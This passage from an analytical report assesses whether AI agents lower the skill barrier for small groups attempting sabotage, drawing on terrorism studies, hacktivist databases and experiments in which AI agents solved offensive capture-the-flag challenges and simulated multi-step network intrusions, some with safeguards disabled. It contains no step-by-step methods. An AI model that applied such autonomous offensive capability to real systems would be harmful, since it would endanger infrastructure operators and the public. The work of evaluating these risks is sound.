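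A related study by Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall of 437 convicted extremists from the same prison and probation system points the other way. The sample came from a dataset of 490 that GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes as close to the entire convicted extremist population of England and Wales from 2010 to 2021. Attackers who had radicalised mainly online were the least successful, and police most often foiled their plots at the planning stage. They also showed less intent and capability than people who had radicalised through personal contact. The internet may attract less committed people, or it may be a poor substitute for meeting in person.

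The internet is the closest precedent for AI as a source of technical help, and its effects have been mixed. An earlier study by Gill and Corner found that lone actors increasingly used the internet, which changed how they learned but did not increase their number. If AI is just a better search engine, its effect might be similar.

The comparison may not hold, because a chatbot can do part of an experienced teacher's job that a manual can't. Its user can describe what went wrong and ask why. The user still has to notice the fault, describe it properly and practise, and practising takes time and materials and risks discovery. With software, this limit may disappear, because an AI agent can write code, run it, detect failures and try again without the user having to acquire the skill. Kenney's argument is therefore much stronger for physical attacks than for cyber sabotage.

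### The Unabomber

Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, is the best-known lone actor who did acquire unusual skill. He opposed modern technology and the destruction of nature, and his bombs killed three people and injured 23. He began his attacks in 1978 but first killed someone more than seven years later, in December 1985. He killed again in December 1994 and April 1995, and federal agents arrested him in April 1996.

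The long delay before anyone died is consistent with a person learning by trial and error without a teacher, although luck also affects whether a victim survives. Probably the most worrying lesson of his case is that his slow learning may have protected people, and that a knowledgeable adviser might have saved him years.

But Kaczynski's skill did not make him more destructive than cruder attackers. He caused 26 casualties in 17 years, while Copeland caused 132 in two weeks. Kaczynski stood out for how long he stayed free, and *End of the Lone Wolf* attributes part of the deadliness of both Kaczynski and Breivik to the priority they gave to anonymity and secrecy. Most lone actors lack that discipline, and better technical advice would not obviously provide it. Kaczynski himself eventually gave it up to reach an audience. Newspapers published his manifesto in 1995, and his brother recognised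 the ideas in it.

### Why attackers favour simple means

Attackers usually choose methods they can already manage. In Spaaij's data firearms were the most common weapon, and only one person threatened to use chemical or biological weapons, in 1974, without going through with it. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman have tried to explain such choices. In their account, attackers prefer weapons that are multi-purpose, undetectable, removable, destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe for the user. (The initials spell "murderous".)

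Audrey Kurth Cronin, a historian of terrorism and technology, gives a similar list in *Power to the People* (2020). The technologies most useful to violent groups, she argues, are accessible, cheap, simple to use, transportable, concealable, effective, suited to several uses, mature, commercially available and easy to customise. Neither list has had much systematic testing, and with nine or ten criteria almost any choice can look reasonable in hindsight. Still, both imply that an advanced method must be much better than a familiar one to be worth the trouble.

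Terrorists do innovate. Gill and three co-authors use the term "malevolent creativity" for original thinking used to cause harm. In practice this has mostly meant finding new uses for cheap, everyday things, and seldom research at the frontier of knowledge. An AI model's extensive knowledge of advanced science may therefore be something few attackers have looked for.

Chatbots are cheap, simple and useful for many purposes, so they meet many of Cronin's criteria themselves. Their effect on more complicated methods matters more. If an AI agent handles the complicated part, a method that used to need a specialist could become simple for the user, and the historical preference for simple means would no longer be a reason to expect attackers to avoid it. But this only matters if the new method offers the attacker something that the old ones don't.

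Lone actors make similar calculations when choosing a target. Schuurman and colleagues found that constraints such as access and protection influenced the choice for 60% of their sample. Some constraints were personal, such as the chance that friends or family would be caught up in the attack. Information on this was missing for a third of the cases, so the true share may be higher.

Carson, LaFree and Dugan counted incidents and also interviewed activists from the environmental and animal rights movements. The interviews suggest that these movements focus on property partly because members weigh the drawbacks of illegal protest against what it might achieve, and partly because of their moral beliefs. The activists were not a random sample, and people who talk to researchers may well be more moderate than those who don't. If this account is right, AI could affect only part of this reasoning.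 It might lower the effort or perceived risk of an attack, but someone who thinks killing is wrong, or that it would ruin the cause, would have the same reason to hold back as before.

### Which limits AI could relieve

These studies point to eight things that hold small attackers back. Information or software would relieve some of them much more than others.

| Limit | Could information or software relieve it? |
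|---|---|
| Knowledge | Yes, though books and websites already supplied a lot before AI |
| Practice | Partly for physical tasks, much more for tasks that an AI agent can do itself |
| Nerve | No, though encouragement could make a plan seem more achievable |
| Trusted helpers | Yes for advice, no for anything that needs another person on the spot |
| Money | Slightly, by replacing paid expertise |
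| Time | Yes for research and planning, less for obtaining materials or waiting for an opportunity |
| Secrecy | In both directions, since fewer people need to know but a company may hold a record |
| Moral restraint | Not by supplying facts, though a persuasive system might weaken it |

Lack of money was probably not the main constraint on most lone actors. Only 13% of the 55 tried to raise extra funds, which Schuurman and colleagues see as a sign that most attacks are cheap and unsophisticated. A more ambitious plan could cost more.

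Most lone actors neglected secrecy precautions that were already easy to learn about. Only 26% took any measures to keep the plot secret, and 6% protected their data. Even if everyone with missing information had tried to keep the plot secret, the first figure would be only 44%. Carelessness and the wish for recognition seem to explain this better than ignorance does, and an AI model would not correct either in someone who never thinks to ask for advice.

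An AI adviser could replace the friend who knows about computers, and it would be easier to find than a friend willing to break the law. It couldn't replace someone who has to be at the site. It also wouldn't provide company and approval in the same way as the extremist circles where many lone actors sought them. Of the 55, 78% had found encouragement or justification for violence in outside sources, including ideological texts and the example of earlier attackers. Schuurman and colleagues think such exposure helps people overcome the moral barriers to harming others, which may be harder to do alone than in a group.

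Nerve is the hardest limit to study because researchers can't code it from newspaper reports. An attacker risks prison or death, and no amount of explanation removes that risk. But confidence and nerve are connected. Schuurman and colleagues found that many lone actors seemed to form a vague desire to act and start gathering the means before deciding what to do, and they suggest that lone actors may fit their intentions to their capabilities. If so, people who become more capable could also become more ambitious, and the gap between intent and capability would not simply close.

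Attacking through a computer probably requires less nerve than attacking in person. The attacker doesn't have to climb a fence or watch a victim, and can be in another country. Moral restraint and lack of nerve, two limits that AI can't remove, may therefore be weakest for the kind of attack where AI can contribute the most skill.

### Who is missing from the samples

Like the incident records, these samples are biased towards people who attacked or were caught. Gill and colleagues excluded plots that the security services disrupted without a conviction. They also left out left-wing extremists, because British law tends to treat them as ordinary criminals who have damaged property. Radical environmentalists who commit sabotage would mostly fall into that category, so one of the best datasets on how attackers learn contains very little about them.

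The choice of cases probably exaggerates leakage. Schuurman and colleagues started from the 119 people in *Bombing Alone*, ranked them by how much information was available on their planning and preparation, kept 43, and added 12 others. Someone who talked a lot leaves more witnesses and more material for journalists, and so is more likely to be included. Leaks also help the police catch people.

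Missing information can bias the results in the other direction. Gill and colleagues recorded a behaviour as absent in their study of 223 offenders unless they found evidence of it, because news reports rarely list what somebody did not do. The finding that one in ten used the internet to overcome an obstacle is therefore closer to a minimum than an estimate.

*The Base Rate Study* compared lone-actor terrorists with a sample of 2,108 people from the general public and found that the terrorists were more likely to have criminal convictions, military experience and a diagnosed mental disorder. Such a comparison can show how attackers differ from everyone else, but not what stops people who want to attack. To find that out, researchers would need to compare attackers with people who had the same wish and didn't act on it, and nobody has a list of such people.

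An AI adviser would most help someone who would otherwise give up in the first week because the instructions made no sense, and none of these studies includes anyone who gave up that way. The closest substitute is the quarter of the 55 lone actors whom the authorities arrested before they could attack. But they had already reached what Schuurman and colleagues call "advanced stages" of planning and preparation, so they had got past the early obstacles.

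## The record of politically motivated cyber sabotage

If lack of skill holds small groups back anywhere, it should be in cyberattacks, which take more technical knowledge than arson. The record is at least consistent with that. In 2026, after decades of official warnings about "cyberterrorism", terrorism researchers could not confidently attribute a single destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. But groups may have had other reasons not to try, and AI would remove only some of them.

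### Defacements, leaks and blocked websites

*Introducing and Exploring the Extremist Cybercrime Database (ECCD)* (Holt, Chermak and colleagues, 2023) presents a collection of ideologically motivated cyberattacks on targets in the United States from 1998 to 2018. According to *Explaining the Methodology of the Extremist Cybercrime Database (ECCD)* (Chermak, Freilich and colleagues), the team went through more than 120 sources, including news reports, official records and security blogs. They grouped related attacks into "schemes". If hackers break into a company's database, announce the breach on the company's website and then publish the data, that counts as three attacks in one scheme.

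*An Analysis of Far Left Cyberattacks Reported in the Extremist Cybercrime Database* includes the environmental and animal rights cases. The same researchers wrote two matching reports, *An Analysis of Jihadi Cyberattacks Reported in the Extremist Cybercrime Database (ECCD)* and *An Analysis of Far Right Cyberattacks Reported in the Extremist Cybercrime Database*. Some of their tables extend a year or two past 2018.

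| Type of attack | Far left, environmental and animal rights | Jihadi | Far right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defacing a website | 6 | 13 | 3 | 22 |
| Doxing (publishing someone's personal details to harm or embarrass them) | 11 | 5 | 2 | 18 |
| Stealing data | 6 | 5 | 2 | 13 |
| Flooding a website with traffic | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Changing data | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| **All attacks** | **32** | **26** | **14** | **72** |
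| **Schemes** | **19** | **18** | **10** | **47** |

The first four types, none of which counts as cyber sabotage, make up 59 of the 72 attacks, or 82%. The "other" attacks include hijacked Twitter accounts and a hack that made printers produce white nationalist leaflets. The three reports describe no cases involving wiped machines or an interrupted physical process.

The far-left attackers chose similar victims online to those the ALF had chosen offline. Holt and colleagues list three fur businesses or organisations, two hunting-related ones, a farm, and a taxidermist whose personal details activists published after she had posed with a dead tiger. Theft and doxing affected at least 2,853 people. These attacks can frighten victims, but the harm is different from that of having their premises burned down.

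Attacks of this kind were also rare. The 19 far-left schemes date from 2005 to 2019, whereas ELF and ALF supporters committed 239 arsons and bombings in the US in the sixteen years to 2010. The periods and definitions differ, but a movement that found computers an easy way to do damage would presumably have used them more. In 2009 DHS predicted more cyberattacks by environmental and animal liberation groups, according to *Understanding and Applying SAR to Ideological and Nation-State-Sponsored Cybercrimes* (Holt, Chermak and colleagues, 2023). The number did rise, but only from almost nothing to a few a year.

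Michigan State University's *Putting understudied terrorists under a microscope* (2019) describes an earlier study by Holt of far-left attacks in the US, Britain and Canada from 2000 to 2015. Physical attacks declined over that period, while cyberattacks rose to a peak of nine in 2015. The university concludes that cyberattacks happen more often than physical ones and can do more damage. The study covered only website flooding, defacement, data theft and doxing, so it is poor evidence that cyberattacks can do more damage than physical ones.

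Only one of the cyber incidents in that study led to an arrest. Police made an arrest in about a third of the ELF and ALF arsons and bombings, so attacking through a computer was apparently much safer. If fear of prison had been the main thing stopping activists from sabotage, some should have moved online and done serious damage there, but they mostly went online to embarrass people.

A much larger dataset confirms that hacktivists, people who attack computer systems for a political cause, are active. *The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0* (Harry, Entrikin and Lucyshyn) covers 16,382 cyber events recorded worldwide by early 2026. Criminals account for 74.5% of events from 2014 to 2025 and hacktivists for 13.2%, or more than 2,000. The database includes an event only if it had an observable effect on an identifiable victim, so it can't show how often hacktivists fail. The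 researchers began rating the severity of disruption only with events from 2025, so for earlier years it is hard to tell an hour's website outage from real sabotage.

Cyber sabotage by activists is rare, but at least one group has carried it out. The Belarusian Cyber Partisans, who oppose the government in Minsk, said in January 2022 that they had encrypted computers of the state railway to hinder Russian troop movements. In July 2025 they and another group claimed an attack on the Russian airline Aeroflot, which cancelled dozens of flights. These were experienced hackers acting amid a war, so their attacks are a poor guide to what a few amateurs could do.

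### Activists and front personas

Some of the "hacktivists" in the news work for governments. A front persona is a supposed activist group that a state runs or directs. It posts slogans and claims attacks on social media as an independent group would, so the two can look the same from outside. Anyone who mistakes a front persona for an independent group will attribute a military unit's abilities to small groups.

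In late 2023, CyberAv3ngers took over the screens of industrial equipment, including some at US water utilities, and displayed a political message. The group looked like a band of pro-Iranian volunteers, but US agencies have identified it as Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, according to *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026). The State Department has offered up to $10 million for information on six Guard officials connected to the attacks on water utilities.

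The CyberAv3ngers persona publicises and exaggerates the work of a separate hacking team in the same unit, according to an analysis by the security firm DomainTools cited in a report by The Hacker News (2026) on Iranian attacks on water and energy systems. The security company Palo Alto Networks found that, over the 18 months to August 2026, the unit moved from opportunistic defacements to a methodical campaign against equipment from several manufacturers. The unit pays its staff and can wait years for results, so its progress is weak evidence of how fast a small group without those advantages would improve.

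Russia's case is more mixed. In December 2025 the FBI, other US agencies and allied governments issued a joint advisory about four pro-Russia groups that present themselves as hacktivists: Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, NoName057(16), Z-Pentest and Sector16. The agencies linked Cyber Army of Russia Reborn to Russian military intelligence and NoName057(16) to an organisation set up on the Kremlin's behalf, and they described ties between these two groups and the others. Many participants still seemed to be amateurs.

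According to the advisory, the groups had reached operational technology at water, energy and food facilities, and had sometimes caused physical damage. But their attacks were cruder and did less harm than those of professional state hackers. They often didn't understand the process they were interfering with and couldn't predict the effects. Usually the operators temporarily couldn't monitor their equipment and had to run it by hand. The agencies knew of no injuries, and warned that the groups regularly exaggerated what they had achieved.

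These attacks are some of the best evidence of a gap between intent and capability in cyber sabotage, because the attackers were clearly willing to do physical damage and reached the equipment, but a later step seems to have limited them. Some of the groups had state backing that a radical environmental cell would lack, and without it the gap might have been wider.

States also use real volunteers. Harry and colleagues note that Ukraine relied heavily on hacktivist groups, such as the IT Army of Ukraine, early in Russia's full-scale invasion. Some groups therefore don't fit neatly into either "independent" or "front". To judge what AI might add, it is more useful to know whether a state supplied the skill, the money or the choice of target than to know which label fits the group.

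### The attack on French refrigerators

On 11 and 12 October 2026, attackers raised the temperature in refrigerators at about 700 French shops. The victims included large chains, butchers, a slaughterhouse and cooperative food-processing plants. Some supermarkets had to throw away all their perishable food, according to Al-Monitor's *France says Iran behind 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on fridges* (2026), which calls the attack the first cyber sabotage on such a scale in France. Martin reports at least 15 fires. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) puts the estimated losses in the tens of millions of euros.

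France blamed the Shahid Kaveh unit on 9 November. France's cyber crisis centre, which brings together the national cybersecurity agency, the military's cyber command and two intelligence services, cited Farsi text and links to tools and infrastructure that the unit had used to scout other industrial equipment. Paris prosecutors opened a judicial investigation into the unit's head and two deputies. Iran called the accusation "baseless and biased", according to ABC News' *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France* (2026).

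The French government's evidence seems fairly strong, though no court has tested it. Analysts at the security company Recorded Future, who track a group that is probably part of the same unit, say they haven't independently tied that group's infrastructure to the attack. A second wave in early November hit refrigeration in at least 11 European countries, including at British meat suppliers and three sites of France's national blood service. The French report doesn't cover that wave, so it isn't evidence that the same people were responsible for it.

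This attack shows how much damage tampering with exposed equipment can do, even when each target is small. A refrigerator in a village butcher's shop is hardly critical infrastructure, but an attack on seven hundred shops at once is a national emergency, or close to it. To do the same by hand, attackers would have needed people in hundreds of places over two days, which no ELF cell could have managed.

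The total damage is less exceptional. Estimates of the damage from the 2025 arson attack on the power supply in south-east Berlin went as high as €70 million, and the police suspect four people of carrying it out. If France is right, a military unit with years of experience used computers to do damage of roughly the same order as a handful of people may have done with fire. Hacking was therefore not obviously the better method for someone who only wanted to cause expensive damage.

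It is harder to say whether a small group could have carried out the French attack. The attackers' success at so many sites suggests that each site was poorly protected, which would lower the skill needed. But finding the sites, preparing an attack that worked at hundreds of them and launching it within two days took organisation as well as skill. Recorded Future has also found signs that the group it tracks has begun to use AI, so even this case may be an imperfect guide to what attackers could do without it.

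### Getting in and causing lasting damage

An intruder can get into a network by making one computer on it accept their commands, but causing a lasting physical effect is harder. Even if they reach the control systems and understand the physical process, safety equipment and staff may keep that process within limits. Many systems also have a manual mode, so operators can keep working while the computers are repaired.

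The defenders' position usually improves with time. Once they notice an attack, they can close the route the intruder used, and a second attack may have to start from the beginning. They can also restore software from a copy. The French losses were lasting because nobody can restore spoiled food or burnt equipment that way.

The attack in France also shows that access to a system only loosely predicts the effect of an attack. Martin reports that on the same days the attackers targeted equipment at several small hydroelectric plants, and that French officials described the disruption there as moderate. The same unit, with the same resources, got a very different result when it attacked a different physical process.

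Better code helps attackers most with breaking into a system. It helps less with understanding how a particular plant behaves, because much of that knowledge may exist only at the plant. The pro-Russia groups' haphazard results fit this explanation. However, general engineering knowledge is widely available, and attackers who would otherwise have guessed how a process works could use an AI model to learn about it.

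Attackers can sometimes cause physical disruption more easily than the engineering suggests, because they don't always need to reach the machinery. In 2021 criminals attacked the office network of Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The company shut down its pipeline as a precaution, which disrupted fuel supplies along the eastern United States, although the criminals only wanted money. Harry and colleagues count the attack among the major cyber events of recent years.

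### Why terrorists have not used computers to destroy things

Researchers began explaining the absence of cyberterrorism well before language models existed. Giacomello (2004), in *Bangs for the Buck*, weighed its costs against its benefits, found it an inefficient substitute for bombs, and argued that terrorists would do better to use the internet to spread their ideas. About fifteen years later, *More Bucks, Still No Bangs?* judged this forecast largely right, although the 2004 paper and similar studies had underestimated how successful the propaganda would be.

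The comparison between Berlin and France supports the cost argument. But AI could undermine this explanation more directly than the others, because much of the cost of a cyberattack is skilled labour. If an AI agent does a specialist's work for the price of a subscription, cyberattacks become cheaper in a way that bombs and arson have not, and Giacomello's calculation has to be redone.

Maura Conway, a terrorism researcher, puts more weight on skill in *Against Cyberterrorism* (2011). She cites a sample of 404 members of violent Islamist groups, of whom only eight were known to have trained in computing. That is 2% of the sample, or 4.5% of the 178 whose subject of study was known. A group could hire a hacker, but it would risk infiltration and couldn't judge whether the hacker was any good.

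Lack of skill explains the jihadi record better than the hacktivist one. Hacktivists who broke into databases had some relevant skill, yet most chose to leak data, deface websites and embarrass their targets. Perhaps they lacked the specialised knowledge needed for sabotage, but many may not have wanted to damage anything.

Conway later argued the opposite side of the debate in *Is Cyberterrorism a Real Threat?*, written around 2017. Conway accepted that no major attack had happened but expected one before long. Islamic State had recruited Junaid Hussain, who had served a prison sentence in Britain for hacking, so terrorist groups could evidently attract skilled people. Conway also pointed to criminals who sell hacking services, sympathisers who might volunteer online, and the growing number of everyday devices connected to the internet.

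Islamic State's record weakens the recruitment argument. The group had money, a willing hacker and no moral objection to killing, yet its supporters' best-known hacks hijacked the Twitter accounts of US Central Command and *Newsweek*. US forces may have interrupted something worse, since drone strikes killed Hussain and his successor within months of each other in 2015. Still, nearly a decade after Conway's forecast, no terrorist organisation has clearly carried out a destructive cyberattack. Her point about connected devices has proved much more accurate, though a state appears to have exploited such devices most so far.

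Jeppe Jacobsen, in *Cyberterrorism* (2022), adds that the effects of a destructive cyberattack are harder to predict than those of a conventional one. The pro-Russia groups' experience supports this. For activists who want to avoid hurting anyone, this uncertainty is a moral problem as well as a practical one. Someone who sets out to spoil meat and instead starts 15 fires cannot control how much danger they put other people in. This could be one reason why radical environmentalists, whose published guidelines forbade harming anyone, carried out so few destructive cyberattacks.

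Conway and Jacobsen both argue that cyberattacks make poor spectacles. A power cut produces no pictures like those of 11 September 2001. This may matter to jihadists, but saboteurs have often done without such pictures. Whoever cut the power in Berlin in January 2026 caused mainly darkness and cold, and still got the city's attention. ELF cells wanted to cost companies money, which doesn't require an audience.

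Conway considered it a more important problem that the public might mistake a cyberattack for an accident. Attackers can solve this with a credible claim of responsibility, and ELF cells wrote one after nearly every attack. Hacktivists who exaggerate make it harder for other groups to be believed. People can also mistake a physical attack for a cyberattack. The Counter Extremism Project's *The Cyber Terrorism Risk* describes a pipeline explosion that one theory blamed on hackers, until a leaked inspection report concluded that the attackers had used ordinary explosives.

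That case also fits Conway's remark that most infrastructure is easier to blow up than to hack. She is probably right about single sites, and the German arson attacks are recent evidence. Physical attacks lose this advantage when the targets are numerous and far apart, as in France. Hacking may therefore be of little use to a group that wants to hit one hated company, but it might be very useful to a group that wants to disrupt a whole industry.

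Jacobsen also argues that few people are drawn to both hacking and violence, because hackers get their thrill from solving technical puzzles, whereas violent extremists tend to imitate other violent people. He adds that would-be cyberterrorists struggle to build enough trust online to work together. These claims are difficult to test, but they fit a record that shows little overlap between people with the skill to carry out destructive attacks and people who want to.

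If cyberterrorism happens, Jacobsen expects it to come from an antisocial figure like the Unabomber who has learned the necessary skills alone and has little interest in violent spectacle. Such a person needs years of study but no accomplice. An AI agent could shorten or replace that study, and could also replace the hired hacker whom a group has no good reason to trust. The number of potential attackers would then depend much more on how many people want to do this kind of damage.

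## Experiments on what AI adds to an unskilled attacker

Researchers can test whether AI makes up for a lack of skill by giving some unskilled people an AI model, leaving others without one, and setting everyone the same task. For hacking, the task is usually a "capture the flag" challenge, a training exercise in which people try to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text that proves they got in. Unlike incident records, these experiments also count the people who fail or give up.

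### A trial with chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that RAND ran for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants included novices and people with technical backgrounds. Only half could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used the models as chatbots, so they still had to carry out every step themselves.

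The main results come from three "attack chains", each covering an attack from the first step to the last. In most comparisons, AI made no statistically significant difference to how many people finished a chain. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants.

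A result is statistically insignificant when chance alone could fairly easily have produced a difference that large. This depends on the number of people as well as on the size of the effect. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there were 40 novices in each group, and that 20% finished without AI and 38% with it. The standard error of the difference would be

√(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 40 + 0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.10

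or about 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about −1.5 to 37.5 points, so the data would fit both no effect at all and an effect that nearly tripled the success rate. With 80 people in each group, the same percentages would have been significant. An 18-point gain would matter a great deal if it were real, and a trial of this size may simply be too small to confirm it.

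The difference in gains between novices and technical participants is even less certain. If the two tiers were similar in size, the 13-point gap would have a margin of error of nearly 30 points. Aguirre and colleagues say the pattern may reflect "skill-levelling", in which AI helps the least skilled people most. Other studies have found this effect, but this study's data support it only weakly.

On the harder chains, if nearly everyone fails in both groups, even a very large trial would find no difference. But the failures still show that any help the chatbots gave in 2025 wasn't enough to get a beginner, or even most people with some technical background, through a difficult attack in the eight hours they had.

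### Help with getting started

AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to "execution" uplift, which would improve performance on every step. They think AI gave novices some mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on.

In the four-factor product, onboarding mostly affects the number of actors and attempts. Someone who would have given up after an hour keeps going, even if they fail later. The studies of lone actors missed such people. Onboarding could matter little if a later step stops everyone, but it would matter a lot if that step became easier.

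Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but neither result was statistically significant. If AI enabled some weaker participants to finish, they would have lowered the AI group's average speed, so the true gain for a given person may be larger.

The developers' safeguards were on during this trial, and half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused. The results therefore apply to AI as an ordinary customer would have used it in 2025.

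A smaller experiment, *Script Kiddie Uplift* by Che, Poveda and colleagues, found the same mixture of progress and uncertainty. "Script kiddies" is hackers' slang for unskilled attackers who depend on other people's tools. The researchers wrote eight tasks that such an attacker might try and tested ten AI models on them. Most of the models produced functionally complete code. The researchers then recruited 38 novices, who made 101 attempts at the tasks, some with AI-written code and others with only the internet.

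People with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), a statistically significant difference, and they completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. The difference was not significant in a second analysis, which treated each task as a separate small experiment. That analysis estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than one without it, where 50% would mean no difference, and the interval ran from 46% to 72%. Che and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to having only eight tasks. Their finding is therefore more reliable for these tasks than for hacking in general.

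Among people who worked both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of their gap to the best performers. Some of that may be regression to the mean, since people who do badly once tend to do better next time whatever help they get. Still, two separate experiments with 2025 models suggest that the least skilled gain the most, as people worried about unskilled attackers would expect.

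### From helping to delegating

RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agents were Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, used through Claude Code, a program that lets them run commands on a computer. They solved every challenge, including those that almost everyone in the trial had failed, and took less than an hour on each. The total cost was less than $20.

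The researchers contributed only plain instructions, which contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity, and occasional oversight when a process got stuck. They conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do what novices, and even fairly technical people, could not do with the chatbots of 2025.

The two RAND reports came out only four weeks apart, on 28 May and 25 June 2026, but each read alone would have led to nearly the opposite conclusion from the other. RAND's retest shows how useful it can be to repeat a test as the systems change. Trials with people are slow, and the models change while they are under way. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials about their methodological problems. They document "versioned evaluation infrastructure" as one remedy, which should make tests easier to repeat.

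The retest also changes what is useful to measure. With a chatbot, success depends on how well a person understands the advice, applies it and notices mistakes, so researchers have to ask how much better a novice does with AI. The novice's understanding hardly matters when an agent completes the attack itself, so it becomes more useful to ask which parts of an attack the novice still has to do.

A small group would have to choose a target, find a model that will do the work, give it somewhere to start, and avoid getting caught. None of this requires the years of study that Jacobsen expected a cyberterrorist to need, because the model does the technical work. Using an agent also largely removes the risk of infiltration that Conway saw in hiring a hacker, although the agent's developer may be monitoring its use. A novice still can't judge the work properly and might not notice if the agent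 misunderstands the goal or wrongly reports success, but a failed attempt costs only a few dollars.

The retest was not a trial of novices, because researchers typed the instructions, which may have been clearer than a beginner's even without any technical content. Sperisen and colleagues accept that some people would still find installing and running the software daunting, but add that a chatbot can help with that too. In one case, a model built on progress another model had already made on the same system, which saved time and money. Some of the reported speed may therefore depend on the order of the tests.

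The NeuroGrid hacking competition provides some evidence about people who direct AI agents. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight with 958 human-only teams. All teams had 72 hours to attempt 36 challenges. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one, against 46% of the human-only teams, and the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. This is consistent with skill-levelling but is weak evidence for it, because teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, and people who enter a competition with a working agent are probably not typical beginners.

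### AISI's simulated networks

Capture-the-flag challenges usually test one skill at a time. A real intrusion may need dozens of steps across many machines, and an agent can fail at any step. AISI therefore builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model starts with some access and has to reach a goal without human help.

The first of these, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. AISI describes it as a 32-step attack across about 20 machines and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The second, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system. The newest, Zero Energy, is a company network with stronger security.

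| Range | Date of result | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
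| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 |

The April results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users, was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a weakly defended company. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the publicly available models in RAND's retest, averaged 16. This qualifies the retest, because Opus 4.6 beat every one of RAND's challenges in under an hour but got only halfway through the simulated attack.

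Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the office part of the network and was never properly tested on the industrial part. AISI cautioned that the failure didn't show the model was bad at attacking operational technology. A month later, a newer version became the first model to finish Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to an AISI post quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

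Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path planted for a model to find, but Zero Energy had no planted path. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 to get through the range, and that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

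These results show that the newest models can now reliably carry out long attacks on their own, on a simulated network without defenders. This overturns a judgement from earlier in the same year, when Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, as TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* reported.

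### Four conditions behind the results

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, according to its December 2026 blog post on Zero Energy, so the results do not reflect what the public versions would do. Safeguards matter less if an equally capable open-weight model is available. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports an AISI analysis that found open models trailed closed ones in cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten months previously. If that lag held for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in mid-November, an open model would match it between about March and June 2027. The lag may not hold for such a large jump in ability. But in November the NCSC already linked a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks partly to cheap, capable open models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’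 in AI-driven attacks*).

Zero Energy also had good security settings but no active defenders to watch the network or remove the intruder. In terms of the DHS example, the experiment tested the equipment without the guards. Fifteen hours is a long time to spend inside a monitored network, but many small organisations have nobody looking for intruders, and they may be well within a small group's reach.

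A setup error gave the models more starting access than AISI had intended. If the error removed a difficult step, the success rate on the intended network would have been lower. The error probably doesn't explain the whole result, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, presumably with the same extra access. In all these ranges, the model starts with a foothold that someone else has arranged. A real attacker has to get that foothold, and the tests provide little evidence of how hard that is.

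Finally, the computing budget affects the outcome. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on its first two ranges. Performance rose by a roughly constant amount each time the budget grew by the same factor, with no observed plateau. Better-funded attackers should therefore get more from the same model. But a typical run cost $168, which the four people with a laptop could have afforded.

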